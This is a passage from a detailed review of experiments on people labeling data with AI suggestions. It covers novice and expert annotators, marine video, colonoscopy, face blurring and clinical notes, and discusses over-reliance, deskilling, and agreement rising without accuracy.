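| Expert | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.896 |
| Gap | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.086 |

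The average gap has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.086, and both people now score higher than they did unaided. But the expert still scores 0.35 higher on the fifth of the items where the AI is wrong, and those items account for four fifths of the remaining gap. If the purpose of the review is to catch the AI system's mistakes, the relevant gap is 0.35, not the average.

The average gap also depends on how good the suggestions are. If the same two people kept the same habits but the suggestions were right only half the time, the novice would score 0.60, no better than unaided. The expert would score 0.785, worse than unaided, and the gap would be 0.185. With suggestions that are right 95% of the time, the gap would be less than 0.04. A project that finds the gap closed on easy documents, where the suggestions are good, could therefore see it reopen on harder ones.

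*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared experienced tutors with novices recruited online. Both groups made tutoring decisions with suggestions from an AI system that was right about 80% of the time. The novices followed the suggestions more often and had higher overall accuracy, but they also accepted more of the wrong ones. The experts sometimes rejected suggestions that were right. Average accuracy alone would make the novices look like the better reviewers.

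As *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out, people can reach the same team accuracy by accepting good advice more often or by getting better at telling good advice from bad. Researchers can distinguish the two by reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong suggestions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) does this for 122 items on which the AI model had low confidence. One form of help raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points where it was wrong (p = 0.213). Concluding from these p-values that the help worked only where the model was right would be the mistake Gelman and Stern warn about. Standard errors worked back from the p-values suggest that the 12.1-point difference between the two gains has a p-value of roughly 0.11. People adopted 77% of the right suggestions and 61% of the wrong ones,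 so they could tell them apart only slightly.

Researchers can also measure skill on a continuous scale instead of sorting people into two groups. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, did so with 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then in conversation with an AI model. They estimated how much a person's solo ability still mattered with the AI model's help, where 1 would mean as much as before and 0 would mean not at all. They found 0.46, with a plausible range of 0.24 to 0.77, so AI help roughly halved the advantage of the more able people. They also report that the variance in ability shrank by 59%, which means the standard deviation shrank by about 35%. Some of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, since people who already answer most questions correctly have little room to improve.

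The ranking of the participants also changed. Their ability alone and their ability with AI help correlated at only 0.34 in the main analysis and 0.64 in a subsample with more precise measurements. A project that selects annotators by an unaided test may therefore miss some of the people who would do best with suggestions.

Riedl and Weidmann also reanalyzed 65,840 answers from an earlier experiment, in which people received AI advice with an explanation but couldn't reply. Such one-way advice is more like a suggested label than a conversation is. On every item the AI system got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it.

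### Pooled evidence on people working with AI

A novice with an AI system can match an expert and still do worse than the AI system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was similar (g = −0.27) in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do in most labeling.

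The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better (g = −0.54). One research team ran similar experiments on several tasks, each with an AI system that was right 73% of the time. With AI help, people's accuracy rose from 81% to 90% at identifying bird pictures, and from 55% to 69% at spotting fake hotel reviews, which was still below the AI system's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system.

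If the same holds for different people on one task, and the system is weaker than the experts but stronger than the novices, experts would improve the suggestions, while novices would do better than they do unaided but make the suggestions worse on average. This is an extrapolation, because the pooled results compare tasks, not people. One exception to the pattern is the process-description study, where the suggestions were slightly better than unaided people's labels, but the reviewed labels were better than both.

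The type of participant, such as doctors, students or paid online workers, made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers pay less attention to it. But a non-significant result does not show that expertise is irrelevant. Different types of participants mostly did different tasks with different systems, which could easily hide an effect of experience.

The average loss may also depend on which studies are included. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone again estimated a loss in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which used AI agents to find and summarize 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).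 The estimate of the loss comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Paid online workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, which would be surprising if AI mainly helped the least skilled. But online workers are not necessarily novices, and they may care less about the result.

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI system was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. The typical study had one session, about 30 items, no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 included a condition with feedback. Results were somewhat better with feedback (g = 0.12, against −0.17 without it), although neither figure was clearly different from zero. An annotator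 on a long project who regularly sees corrected labels might learn where the suggestions fail and become less of a novice. None of the 74 studies tested this by giving feedback to only some participants.

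## Novices and experienced workers annotating video

Much of the skill in annotating video is noticing brief or small details, such as a dolphin that surfaces for a second or a face only a few pixels wide at the edge of a crowd. In two experiments, researchers gave AI suggestions to video annotators with different levels of experience. In the first, the suggestions helped non-experts but made little difference to experts. In the second, researchers compared an AI system that made few suggestions with one that made many, and later had all the annotators work without either system.

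### Labeling sea animals in real time

Watchers on boats record the whales, dolphins and other animals they see, and biologists use these records to estimate population sizes. *Man and the Machine* (Radeta, Freitas and colleagues, 2024) studied a video version of this task, in which 34 annotators labeled animals as they appeared, with and without AI suggestions. The interface was simple and offered only a few labels, because someone watching a live feed has to choose fast. The footage came from four dolphin-watching trips and from YouTube. Some of the annotators were experts in the subject, though not necessarily in annotating.

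The suggestions came from a small image-recognition network of a type designed for phones. To train it, two of the researchers drew boxes around 19,857 animals in 10,010 online images, then roughly doubled the set with flipped, recolored, blurred and noisy copies. Its accuracy averaged 71% on 15 test clips. It reached 89% for seabirds and 88% for sea turtles, but only 68% for seals, 60% for whales and 49% for dolphins, the animals the trips went out to see. A current model would be far more accurate, so the results apply to suggestions that are often wrong.

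Non-experts benefited most, and with AI they came close to the level of experts, who did as well as the model or better. Petteri Nurmi, one of the researchers, says in *AI making waves in marine data collection* (2024), a news item from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT), that AI made amateurs more accurate and had no effect on experts. The gap therefore narrowed because non-experts improved, with no decline among experts. However, with only 34 people split between two levels of experience, the study could have missed a moderate gain or loss among the experts.

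The non-experts did not necessarily become better at recognizing animals. The model was nearly as good as the experts on some material, so anyone who accepted all its suggestions there would have come close to expert level. Doing the same for dolphins would have led to many mistakes. Measuring annotators' accuracy separately for correct and incorrect suggestions would help show whether they were using their own judgment or copying the model.

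The assistance helped most when an animal was partly hidden or visible only briefly, even though such animals are also hard for a model to recognize. A person who glances away from a live feed misses the animal for good, while the model processes every frame. Part of the non-experts' gain on this task probably came from the model making up for lapses in attention, which is easier than making up for a lack of expertise.

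### Timing errors and the follow-up study

Radeta and colleagues compared people with the model by adding up how long each marked an animal as visible, because drawing a box in every frame would have taken too much work. A total can hide timing errors, however. If a dolphin is visible from second 10 to second 20 and the annotator marks it from 13 to 23, the total is correct even though the annotator missed the first three seconds and marked three extra seconds at the end.

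This is the typical mistake in real-time work, because people react late both when an animal appears and when it dives. The researchers call the first delay latency and the second overflow. They found that marking start and end points was the hardest part of the task, and that AI assistance could also lead people to mark an animal for longer than it was visible.

A follow-up study used 51,963 images with labels from the different groups to train new models. Labels that combined AI and expert annotations worked best, because the AI reduced latency and overflow and made the labels more consistent. At 30 frames a second, an annotator who reacts three seconds late to a dive labels 90 frames of empty water as "dolphin", and a model trained on those frames learns from the mistake. AI therefore improved the experts' labels as training data even though it did not improve their accuracy as observers,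 a benefit that a project testing only accuracy might have missed.

As in the experiment on process descriptions, some of the gain may also come from shared conventions, because the same two researchers labeled both the model's training images and the gold-standard footage.

### Whether experienced people can gain too

Doctors performing a colonoscopy also work from live video, and can miss a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall, that is on screen only briefly. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after they used software that detects polyps. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. Among the seven doctors with 100 to 1,000 earlier procedures, that share rose from 31.9% to 39.5%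 with the software. Among the six with more than 1,000, it went from 28.3% to 26.7%.

The unadjusted odds ratios for the two groups are 1.37 and 0.92. A direct comparison, using standard errors calculated from their confidence intervals, gives a p-value of about 0.01. This is better evidence of a difference than a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other, but with only 13 doctors, a few unusual ones could still change the finding. The less experienced doctors had the higher detection rate from the start, so the finding doesn't show a skill gap closing. The two groups also saw different patients, which makes their rates hard to compare.

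In a Danish trial of the same software, non-experts probably gained about as much from AI as experts did, although only the experts' gain was statistically significant. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports that experts found adenomas, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, in 59.9% of patients with AI and 47.3% without. The rate for all doctors together rose by almost exactly the same amount, from 46.6% to 59.1%. The non-experts must therefore also have gained about 12 points, unless experts treated very different shares of the two patient groups. The non-experts probably treated too few patients for a gain of that size to reach significance.

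The Danish result is therefore good evidence that suggestions can help experts, but weak evidence that they help experts more than others. The Danish experts were missing adenomas that the software could detect, whereas Radeta and colleagues' experts were watching for large animals they already knew well, with help from a model that was often wrong.

### Many suggestions or few

A face detector gives every possible face a confidence score, and the annotation tool suggests a box only if the score passes a threshold that the tool's builder chooses. A high threshold produces few boxes, nearly all of them correct, so precision is high and recall is low. Lowering the threshold finds more of the real faces but also puts boxes around posters, shadows and the backs of heads.

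In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) compared two kinds of AI suggestions with 78 professional annotators who marked faces in video so that the faces could be blurred. One group worked by hand, one used a "restrained" AI system with high precision, and one used a "zealous" system with high recall. The annotators worked more than 3,466 hours in total, an average of 44 hours each, whereas most experiments on people working with AI last a single session.

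In this task, missing a face is worse than leaving in a false box, because a missed face leaves someone identifiable, while a false box only blurs a patch of wall. Missed faces also take more work to correct. The annotator can see that a box on the screen contains no face and delete it, but to correct a missed face they have to search the picture for it, draw a box and adjust the box as the face moves.

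To see how much this can matter, suppose a video contains 100 faces, deleting a false box takes 2 seconds, and adding a missed face takes 20. Suppose also that the annotator deletes every false box and finds 60% of the missed faces.

| | Restrained | Zealous |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes shown | 72 | 130 |
| Boxes that are right | 70 | 92 |
| Precision before review | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Recall before review | 0.70 | 0.92 |
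| F1 before review | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Time spent on corrections | 364 seconds | 172 seconds |
| Recall after review | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The two settings have almost the same F1, but when a person reviews the boxes, the zealous setting takes less than half as much correction time as the other and leaves 3 faces unmarked instead of 12. It is faster as long as adding a face takes at least 2.7 times as long as deleting a box.

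If R is the model's recall and h is the share of missed faces that the annotator finds, then recall after review is

$$R + h(1 - R)$$

A high R makes the result depend less on h, which falls when people are tired or trust the software too much. An annotator who stopped looking for missed faces altogether would still reach a recall of 0.92 with the zealous setting, more than a diligent annotator reaches with the restrained setting. The main danger is that an annotator who has deleted dozens of false boxes may start to delete real faces as well. In this example, the annotator would have to delete about 9 of the 92 real faces to lose the advantage in recall.

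As this reasoning predicts, annotators in the experiment who had the zealous AI system finished significantly faster and had higher recall. The result may not carry over to tasks where a false suggestion takes a long time to reject. An annotator can see in a moment that a shadow is not a face, but someone checking a flagged sentence in an AI system's answer may need to search for several minutes to establish that the sentence is right. In such tasks, many false alarms could easily use up the time that correct suggestions save.

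Xu and colleagues also compared novices with veterans, who had done this kind of work before. The veterans were slower, so novices had no speed deficit for AI to make up. Experience may have taught the veterans to look more carefully, in which case the extra time was useful. They may also have had habits that did not suit reviewing boxes. Their experience was in annotating, unlike that of Radeta and colleagues' marine experts, so suggestions may not affect veterans and marine experts in the same way.

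Other video work shows a similar time saving. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025), 18 people marked events in surveillance-style clips and labeled them normal or abnormal. Each person did five clips by hand and five with suggested segments. The suggestions cut the average time by 23% (95% confidence interval 12% to 33%), from 190 to 146 seconds. Drawing and adjusting segments is mostly mechanical, so suggestions can save more time here than in the process descriptions, where they saved no significant time.

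Labels in that study matched a consensus of six annotators equally well with and without suggestions, but this test is lenient because each person's own labels were part of the consensus. The researchers also compared labels in 25-second blocks, so the delays of a few seconds that were a problem for Radeta and colleagues would barely affect the result.

The detectors in all these experiments are out of date. *AI pipeline for annotating marine species* (2026), a tutorial from the Galaxy Training Network, uses a general-purpose model called SAM3. The user types a keyword and the model marks the matching animals in a video, so nobody has to collect 10,000 images and draw boxes on them first. People still correct the result, and the most common errors are false positives. The model therefore marks too much and the person deletes the excess, which is the division of labor that worked best in the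 face experiment.

### After the AI system is removed

In the second part of Xu and colleagues' experiment, after two to three weeks, all the groups worked by hand, including the two that had been using AI. Novices who had used the restrained AI system became slower. Veterans who had used it had lower recall than veterans who had used the zealous one. Some novices from the zealous group also had low recall, but there was no statistical test of this, and a few weak annotators can end up in any group by chance.

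This pattern is surprising if annotators simply came to depend on the AI, because the zealous system found more of the faces for its users, who should then have lost more when it was removed. One possible explanation is that they spent weeks deciding which small, blurred or half-turned candidates were real faces, and may have learned where such faces tend to appear. The restrained system marked mainly the obvious faces, so its users had less practice at the routine work and learned little about the hard cases from its suggestions.

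The evidence for this explanation is thin. The recall result compares veterans from two assisted groups, so on its own it can't show whether one AI system harmed them or they learned something from the other. The study also had only 78 people across three kinds of assistance and two levels of experience, an average of 13 per combination.

Medical students and other beginners can learn from AI marks. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans in two experiments at a Chinese hospital. In the first, novices who had AI help during training were more accurate in the diagnostic work that followed, whether or not they still had the help. In the second, some novices had AI help for the first 15 cases and then worked alone. Their accuracy on the later cases was 0.877, against 0.778 for novices who had never had help.

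Pedersen and colleagues did not find that doctors gained or lost skill from using the software. The less experienced doctors found polyps in 36.3% of procedures after the software was removed, compared with 31.9% before they had used it. But the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start each did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase, which raised the group's average. In a model that accounts for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), so a moderate change in either direction is possible. Patients in the last phase were also older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, and doctors found polyps more often in such patients. The estimate isn't adjusted for these differences.

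A Polish study is more worrying. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports results from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics adopted it. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no comparison group, so changes in the patients or the season could have contributed to the fall. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds ratio after AI was removed was 0.93, against 0.69 in Poland, and the difference between the estimates has a p-value of roughly 0.09. The two studies measured different things, and they conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

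Outside annotation, several recent experiments found that people did worse without AI after using it. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading problems. Those who had used AI solved 76% of the final problems without it, compared with 89% for those who had never had it, and skipped more problems. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether news items were real or fake, a task close to annotation. They did better while they could talk to an AI system, but over time they got worse at spotting fake items alone, while their ability to recognize real ones held steady.

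Other comparisons are less clear. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), puzzle solvers who had asked for AI help later gave 3.42 correct answers a minute when working alone, against 3.86 for those who had not asked. But participants chose whether to ask, and people who find the puzzles hard have more reason to. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), an overview of this research, also describes an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which AI help improved performance immediately but neither helped nor harmed it afterwards.

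He and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on what the AI provides. People who receive a finished solution can accept it without working out how it follows from the problem. In the reading and mathematics experiments, the losses occurred mainly among people who asked for direct solutions. A scan with the suspicious area highlighted shows the novice both the answer and the features that led to it, much like a worked example.

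A suggested box around a half-hidden face can help an annotator learn to recognize similar faces later, but the annotator can also accept the box without looking at it. Annotators can also learn the wrong thing from incorrect suggestions. A non-expert who relied on Radeta and colleagues' model to learn what dolphins look like would have seen wrong suggestions about half the time.

A project can find out which is happening by mixing in items without AI suggestions from the start and scoring them against a gold standard. These items also keep the annotators in practice. One test at the beginning is not enough, because the value of assistance changes as people improve. Jain and colleagues found that their assistance no longer helped raters who had become practiced.

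Learning from AI can also make people's mistakes more alike. In the first experiment by He and colleagues, novices who had AI during training shared more errors than those who had it only during the later work. In the second experiment, early help followed by unaided work reduced shared errors. Shared errors matter to projects that collect several labels for each item and take the majority. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three have learned the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single annotator.

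## Trained annotators labelling specialist text

Some text is hard to label without training in the subject. In a doctor's note, "MS" may mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student, and a layperson is unlikely to know which. People who can label such text are scarce and expensive, which is a reason to give them AI suggestions. Experiments since 2019 have found that suggestions save these annotators time and often make their labels more alike. The gains in accuracy are smaller and less certain.

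### Suggestions from a weak model

In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) chose a task that both people and software found difficult. Medical students had written short explanations in German of how they diagnosed a fictional patient, and annotators marked the steps in their reasoning, such as proposing a hypothesis or weighing evidence. A step can be any length, so even experts often disagree about where one ends and the next begins.

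Five experts first labeled 650 texts, which were used to train a BiLSTM-CRF, a small neural network of a kind that was standard before large language models. Its F1 was only 0.63. The experts then labeled 457 new texts. Three of the experts, chosen at random, saw the model's suggestions, and the other two saw none.

The three annotators with suggestions took 35% less time per text than they had on the earlier texts. The two controls took 21% less, presumably because of practice, so only the remaining 14 percentage points could be due to the suggestions. Even that is uncertain with five people, since one control cut their time by 36%, more than two of the three assisted annotators did, while the other became slower. In a parallel experiment with four annotators and texts about school teaching, time fell by 20% with suggestions and 11% without.

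To test consistency, the researchers gave annotators 50 texts they had already labeled, without telling them the texts were repeats. Assisted annotators matched their own earlier labels about as well as the controls did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74 to 0.79, against 0.78 to 0.80 for the controls). In medicine, agreement between annotators was slightly higher with suggestions than without (0.66 against 0.63, excluding one phase in which a control annotator used one label very differently). In teaching, it was somewhat higher with suggestions (0.75 against 0.69).

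The suggestions also biased the annotators slightly. Both groups agreed with the model about equally before the experiment, but once the suggestions appeared, the assisted group's agreement with it was about 0.1 higher than the control group's. In medicine, part of this difference remained when the annotators went back to working without suggestions, so they may have learned to label more like the model. Schulz and colleagues consider the bias negligible, because an assisted and an unassisted annotator agreed with each other about as well as two unassisted ones. Annotators in medicine also accepted only 56% of the suggestions, which suggests they weren't following them blindly. But the study measured speed and agreement, not accuracy, so it can't show whether the labels improved.

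### When the right label is missing from the list

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) also measured accuracy in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*. Their 18 participants tagged medical notes by highlighting each medical term and then matching it to one of more than 400,000 concepts in a standard vocabulary. The researchers call them clinicians and domain experts, although 14 were third- or fourth-year medical students.

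In the first experiment, one group had only a search box. A second group also saw ten recommended labels for each term, from an algorithm published in 2020. A third saw the same recommendations in a deliberately weakened form. The median time to label a term was 6 seconds without recommendations and 3 seconds with either version. Recall was the share of terms for which a participant got both the wording and the concept right. It was 80% with the full recommendations and 76% in each of the other groups. With five to seven people per group, the difference in recall was not significant.

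The weakened version separates the effect of a bad list from the effect of a hard term. Software usually fails on terms that are also hard for people, so when annotators do badly on terms with wrong recommendations, the list may have misled them or they may have failed anyway. The researchers took terms for which the algorithm had found the right label and, for a quarter of those that needed some interpretation, deleted that label from the list. They could then compare results on the same terms with the right label in the list, without it, and with no list.

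On these terms, recall averaged 53% with the weakened list and 76% in both other groups. Participants therefore did worse with a list that lacked the right answer than with no list, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. Some labeled "echo" as ultrasonography, which was on the list, when a search would have found echocardiogram.

Participants with recommendations coped much better with the algorithm's natural failures than with deleted labels. On terms the algorithm could not handle, they searched for a better label more than 80% of the time, and their recall was nearly as high as that of the group without a list (48% to 49%, against 52%). On terms with a deleted label, they searched only 73% of the time. They seem to have learned which kinds of terms the algorithm was good at and checked those less carefully. This usually saves time, but it makes people more likely to miss the software's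 mistakes on things that look easy.

### Less initiative with pre-filled labels

In a second experiment with the same participants, the software pre-filled labels for the 76% of terms whose wording exactly matched an entry in the vocabulary. Participants corrected most of the errors, but the median participant left 17% of the wrong labels unchanged. When the software also marked phrases that should have had no label, participants kept a third of those marks.

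The larger problem was with terms that the software had not marked. Participants with pre-filled labels found 58% of them, while participants who started from a blank note found 74%. The same people had also done better in the first experiment, where nothing was pre-filled. The loss was greatest for compound terms. Everyone who worked from a blank note marked "RV thrombus", a blood clot in the right side of the heart, but only 46% of the others did, possibly because the software had already marked a shorter phrase inside it. The participants did not notice this, and all of them said in the exit survey that the pre-filled labels had made it easier to find the remaining terms.

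Overall recall was still slightly higher with pre-filled labels. By a rough calculation, annotators who had them marked about 99% of the pre-filled terms and 58% of the rest, or 89% of all terms. Annotators who didn't have them marked about 89% and 74% of the same two groups, or 85% overall. That improvement is useful for counting diagnoses but might not be for training a better model, because the terms the old software missed matter most for training a new one.

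Levy and colleagues conclude that pre-filled marks should have high precision, even if the software then misses more terms. The opposite worked for Xu and colleagues' face annotators, perhaps because a false box around a shadow is easier to spot than a wrongly marked phrase in a medical note. But Levy and colleagues' annotators failed to add missing terms, which is also a reason to mark more, so that fewer are left for people to add. The experiment did not compare high-precision marking with more complete marking, so the best balance for text is still unknown.

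### Language models and reports of attacks

In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (July 2024 version) on work for the Global Terrorism Database. The database's staff first group news reports that describe the same attack, then fill in fields such as the location, the weapon and the number of people killed. New staff train for weeks before they group reports on their own.

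Without human help, the model exactly reproduced 203 of the experts' 371 event sets in 500 reports, for an F1 of 0.63. The experts' sets were the gold standard, so there is no separate human score, and the model could not have outscored the experts.

For the second step, experts filled in nine fields for 212 event sets. The model's answers matched theirs about 55% of the time, which was not significantly different from how often experts matched each other. This comparison makes the model look better than it is, because in a wider test language models often supplied an answer that the reports did not contain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) gave a value in 554 of the 726 cases where the right entry was "not available".

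Experts who could see the model's suggestions took 25% less time than experts working alone. They used about 60% of the suggestions overall, ranging from 92% of those for the country to 40% of those for the exact location. In *AnnoABSA*, Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had eight experienced annotators label opinions in restaurant reviews with and without suggestions from Google's Gemma 3, a 2025 model. With suggestions, the average time per sentence fell by about 30%, from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds, but the researchers did not measure the quality of the labels.

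Gu and colleagues report the quality of the assisted experts' work as agreement between annotators, which rose. This rise is hard to interpret, because three annotators who accept the same wrong suggestion agree perfectly. Under the database's rules, for example, a bomb attack meant to kill a particular politician counts as an assassination, but the models lacked this rule and often suggested "bombing".

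### A randomized trial on drug side effects

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) measured time, accuracy and agreement in the same experiment. The paper concerns immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumors. In up to 40% of patients, these drugs also make the immune system attack healthy organs. Hospitals' coded records miss many of these side effects, so research staff must look for them in doctors' notes.

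Sixteen research coordinators and one nurse took part after an hour of training. They looked for inflammation of the lungs, liver, colon, heart, thyroid and skin. For each condition, they recorded a severity grade from 0 (absent) to 5, whether the doctor attributed it to the drug, and how certain the doctor was. They did this separately for current and past episodes.

The suggestions came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. The system detects each condition, grades it, and then looks for the attribution and certainty. It runs the first two steps three times, and a further call to the model resolves any differences. This repetition raised F1 for detecting current side effects from 0.78 to 0.92, at a total cost of about two cents a note. Participants saw the suggested labels already filled in, with the supporting passages highlighted in the note.

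Each participant labeled ten notes with this system and ten without it, and the order and the sets of notes rotated between participants. The median time per note fell from 428 seconds without the system to 242 with it. In a model that accounts for each person labeling several notes, the system saved an average of 2.7 minutes per note (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.9).

Part of that saving may come from the interface, because participants without AI help worked in a spreadsheet, which lacked the highlighted passages, structured form and keyboard shortcuts. Even so, the trial gives a more cautious estimate than the same group's earlier field study. The researchers measured both times in the trial and found that people worked 1.8 times as fast with AI. The field study's figure was 3.7 times, based on two coordinators who averaged 161 seconds with AI against an estimated 600 without it.

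Accuracy improved less. Participants got all six current grades right in 33 of 170 notes (19.4%) without help and 44 (25.9%) with it. This measure is strict, since one wrong grade makes the whole note count as wrong. The odds ratio was 1.45 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 2.08), so the true benefit could be very small. The table shows the accuracy of individual labels, for current and past episodes combined, and the agreement between participants in each set of notes.

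| Label | Accuracy, unaided → assisted | Alpha in note set A | Alpha in note set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity grade | 0.800 → 0.843 | 0.22 → 0.85 | 0.51 → 0.82 |
| Attribution | 0.864 → 0.928 | 0.22 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.75 |
| Certainty | 0.798 → 0.855 | 0.18 → 0.84 | 0.44 → 0.74 |

The gain for attribution is convincing. The researchers used a sign test, which only counts how many people improved, and got a p-value of 0.00003. This is the lowest possible with 16 people, so all 16 participants in this analysis must have done better with help.

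For severity grades, eight people improved, six got worse and two stayed the same (sign test, p = 0.791). This test doesn't account for the size of each change, however, and the 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from a loss of 0.6 percentage points to a gain of 8.6.

Grading accuracy also became much more uniform. The standard deviation between participants, calculated from the published intervals, fell from about 0.08 to 0.03. Weaker annotators probably improved towards the model's level, while some stronger ones declined towards it. If so, the skill gap narrowed partly because some of the best annotators became less accurate. But each person labeled different notes in the two conditions, so some of the individual changes are due to chance, and the paper does not break the results down by unaided skill.

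The trial may also overstate the quality of the suggestions, because its notes came from the collection on which the researchers had compared models and chosen the best one. On 884 new notes in 2025, the system's F1 was 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past ones, compared with the earlier 0.92, although the researchers calculated these figures slightly differently. In a conference abstract, Bitterman (2025), a member of the same group, had reported accuracy of 98% for the system and 66% for coordinators. The results on the new notes are a better guide to what staff would see in daily use.

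### How agreement can rise without accuracy

In the trial, grading accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points, while agreement on current grades went from poor to very good. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose annotators answer yes or no, each is the correct answer for half the items, and unaided annotators make their mistakes independently. Two unaided annotators who are each right 76% of the time agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.76² + 0.24² = 64% of items. Chance would give 50%, so alpha is 0.27.

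If both people now get the same suggestions, and each keeps 95% of them and changes a random 5%, their labels match whenever both keep a suggestion or both change it. That happens 0.95² + 0.05² = 91% of the time, which gives an alpha of 0.81.

| | Right labels | Matching labels | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 76% | 64% | 0.27 |
| Unaided, after more training | 81% | 69% | 0.38 |
| Suggestions that are right 84% of the time | 81% | 91% | 0.81 |
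| Suggestions that are right 60% of the time | 59% | 91% | 0.81 |

Poor suggestions produce the same alpha as good ones if people accept them equally often, so annotators can agree closely and still be wrong. High accuracy does guarantee high agreement, since two people who are each right 95% of the time must match on at least 90% of items.

The first three rows resemble the trial, where accuracy on current grades rose from 0.763 to 0.809. If people's mistakes had stayed independent, that improvement would have raised alpha by about 0.1. The actual increases were 0.63 and 0.31. The comparison is rough because real grades have six levels and some notes mislead everyone, but most of the increase must have come from people making the same choices on the same notes, including the same mistakes.

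Gallifant and colleagues also think the convergence probably came from anchoring on the model's suggestions. Their field study fits this explanation, because the two coordinators' grades agreed more closely with the model's (0.89 on Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to alpha) than with each other (0.80).

In a late phase of the reasoning study, Schulz and colleagues gave each assisted annotator suggestions from a personal model trained on that annotator's own earlier labels. Agreement within the assisted group fell from 0.76–0.80 to 0.72 in teaching, and from 0.60–0.73 to 0.43 in medicine. The researchers think agreement fell because the models steered annotators towards different labels. However, the personal models were also less accurate, and medical annotators who worked without suggestions disagreed badly on the same texts, so those texts may have been unusually hard.

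Sometimes higher agreement does mostly reflect better work. In *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework* (Lu, Burke and colleagues, 2026), trained reviewers who were not dermatologists searched patients' notes for skin reactions to the same family of drugs. Two reviewers worked without AI help, and two others had suggestions and supporting excerpts from GPT-4o (August 2024 version). F1 was 0.77 without help and 0.88 with it. The unaided pair agreed on 76.5% of patients and the assisted pair on 92.6%.

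If each reviewer's mistakes had been independent of their partner's, these levels of accuracy would have produced matches on about 74% of patients without help and 85% with it. So better accuracy can explain roughly two thirds of the increase in agreement, and shared mistakes the rest. But each group had only two people, so the assisted pair may have been better reviewers to begin with. The time saving is also uncertain, because the paper puts it at about half, while the reviewers' own estimates were 15 minutes per chart without help and 10 with it, a reduction of a third.

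### Standardization and complacency

Gallifant and colleagues argue that convergence can be valuable in itself. They consider consistency between reviewers as important as each reviewer's accuracy for drug safety monitoring and patient registries, and say that standardization may be as valuable as the time saved. Doctors' notes are often vague about severity, and annotators fill the gaps differently. If one hospital's staff give higher grades than another's, a drug can look more dangerous at the first hospital even when the patients are equally ill. Giving both staffs the same AI suggestions would reduce that difference.

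This argument works best when the shared errors affect everything being compared equally. If the model grades every case of colitis one step too low, researchers can still tell which of two drugs causes more severe colitis. But if it tends to miss an unusual form of heart inflammation that only one drug causes, consistent labels will make that drug look safer than it is. Collecting more notes would not help, because shared mistakes do not cancel out. Switching models could also shift the labels in a way that looks like a change in the patients.

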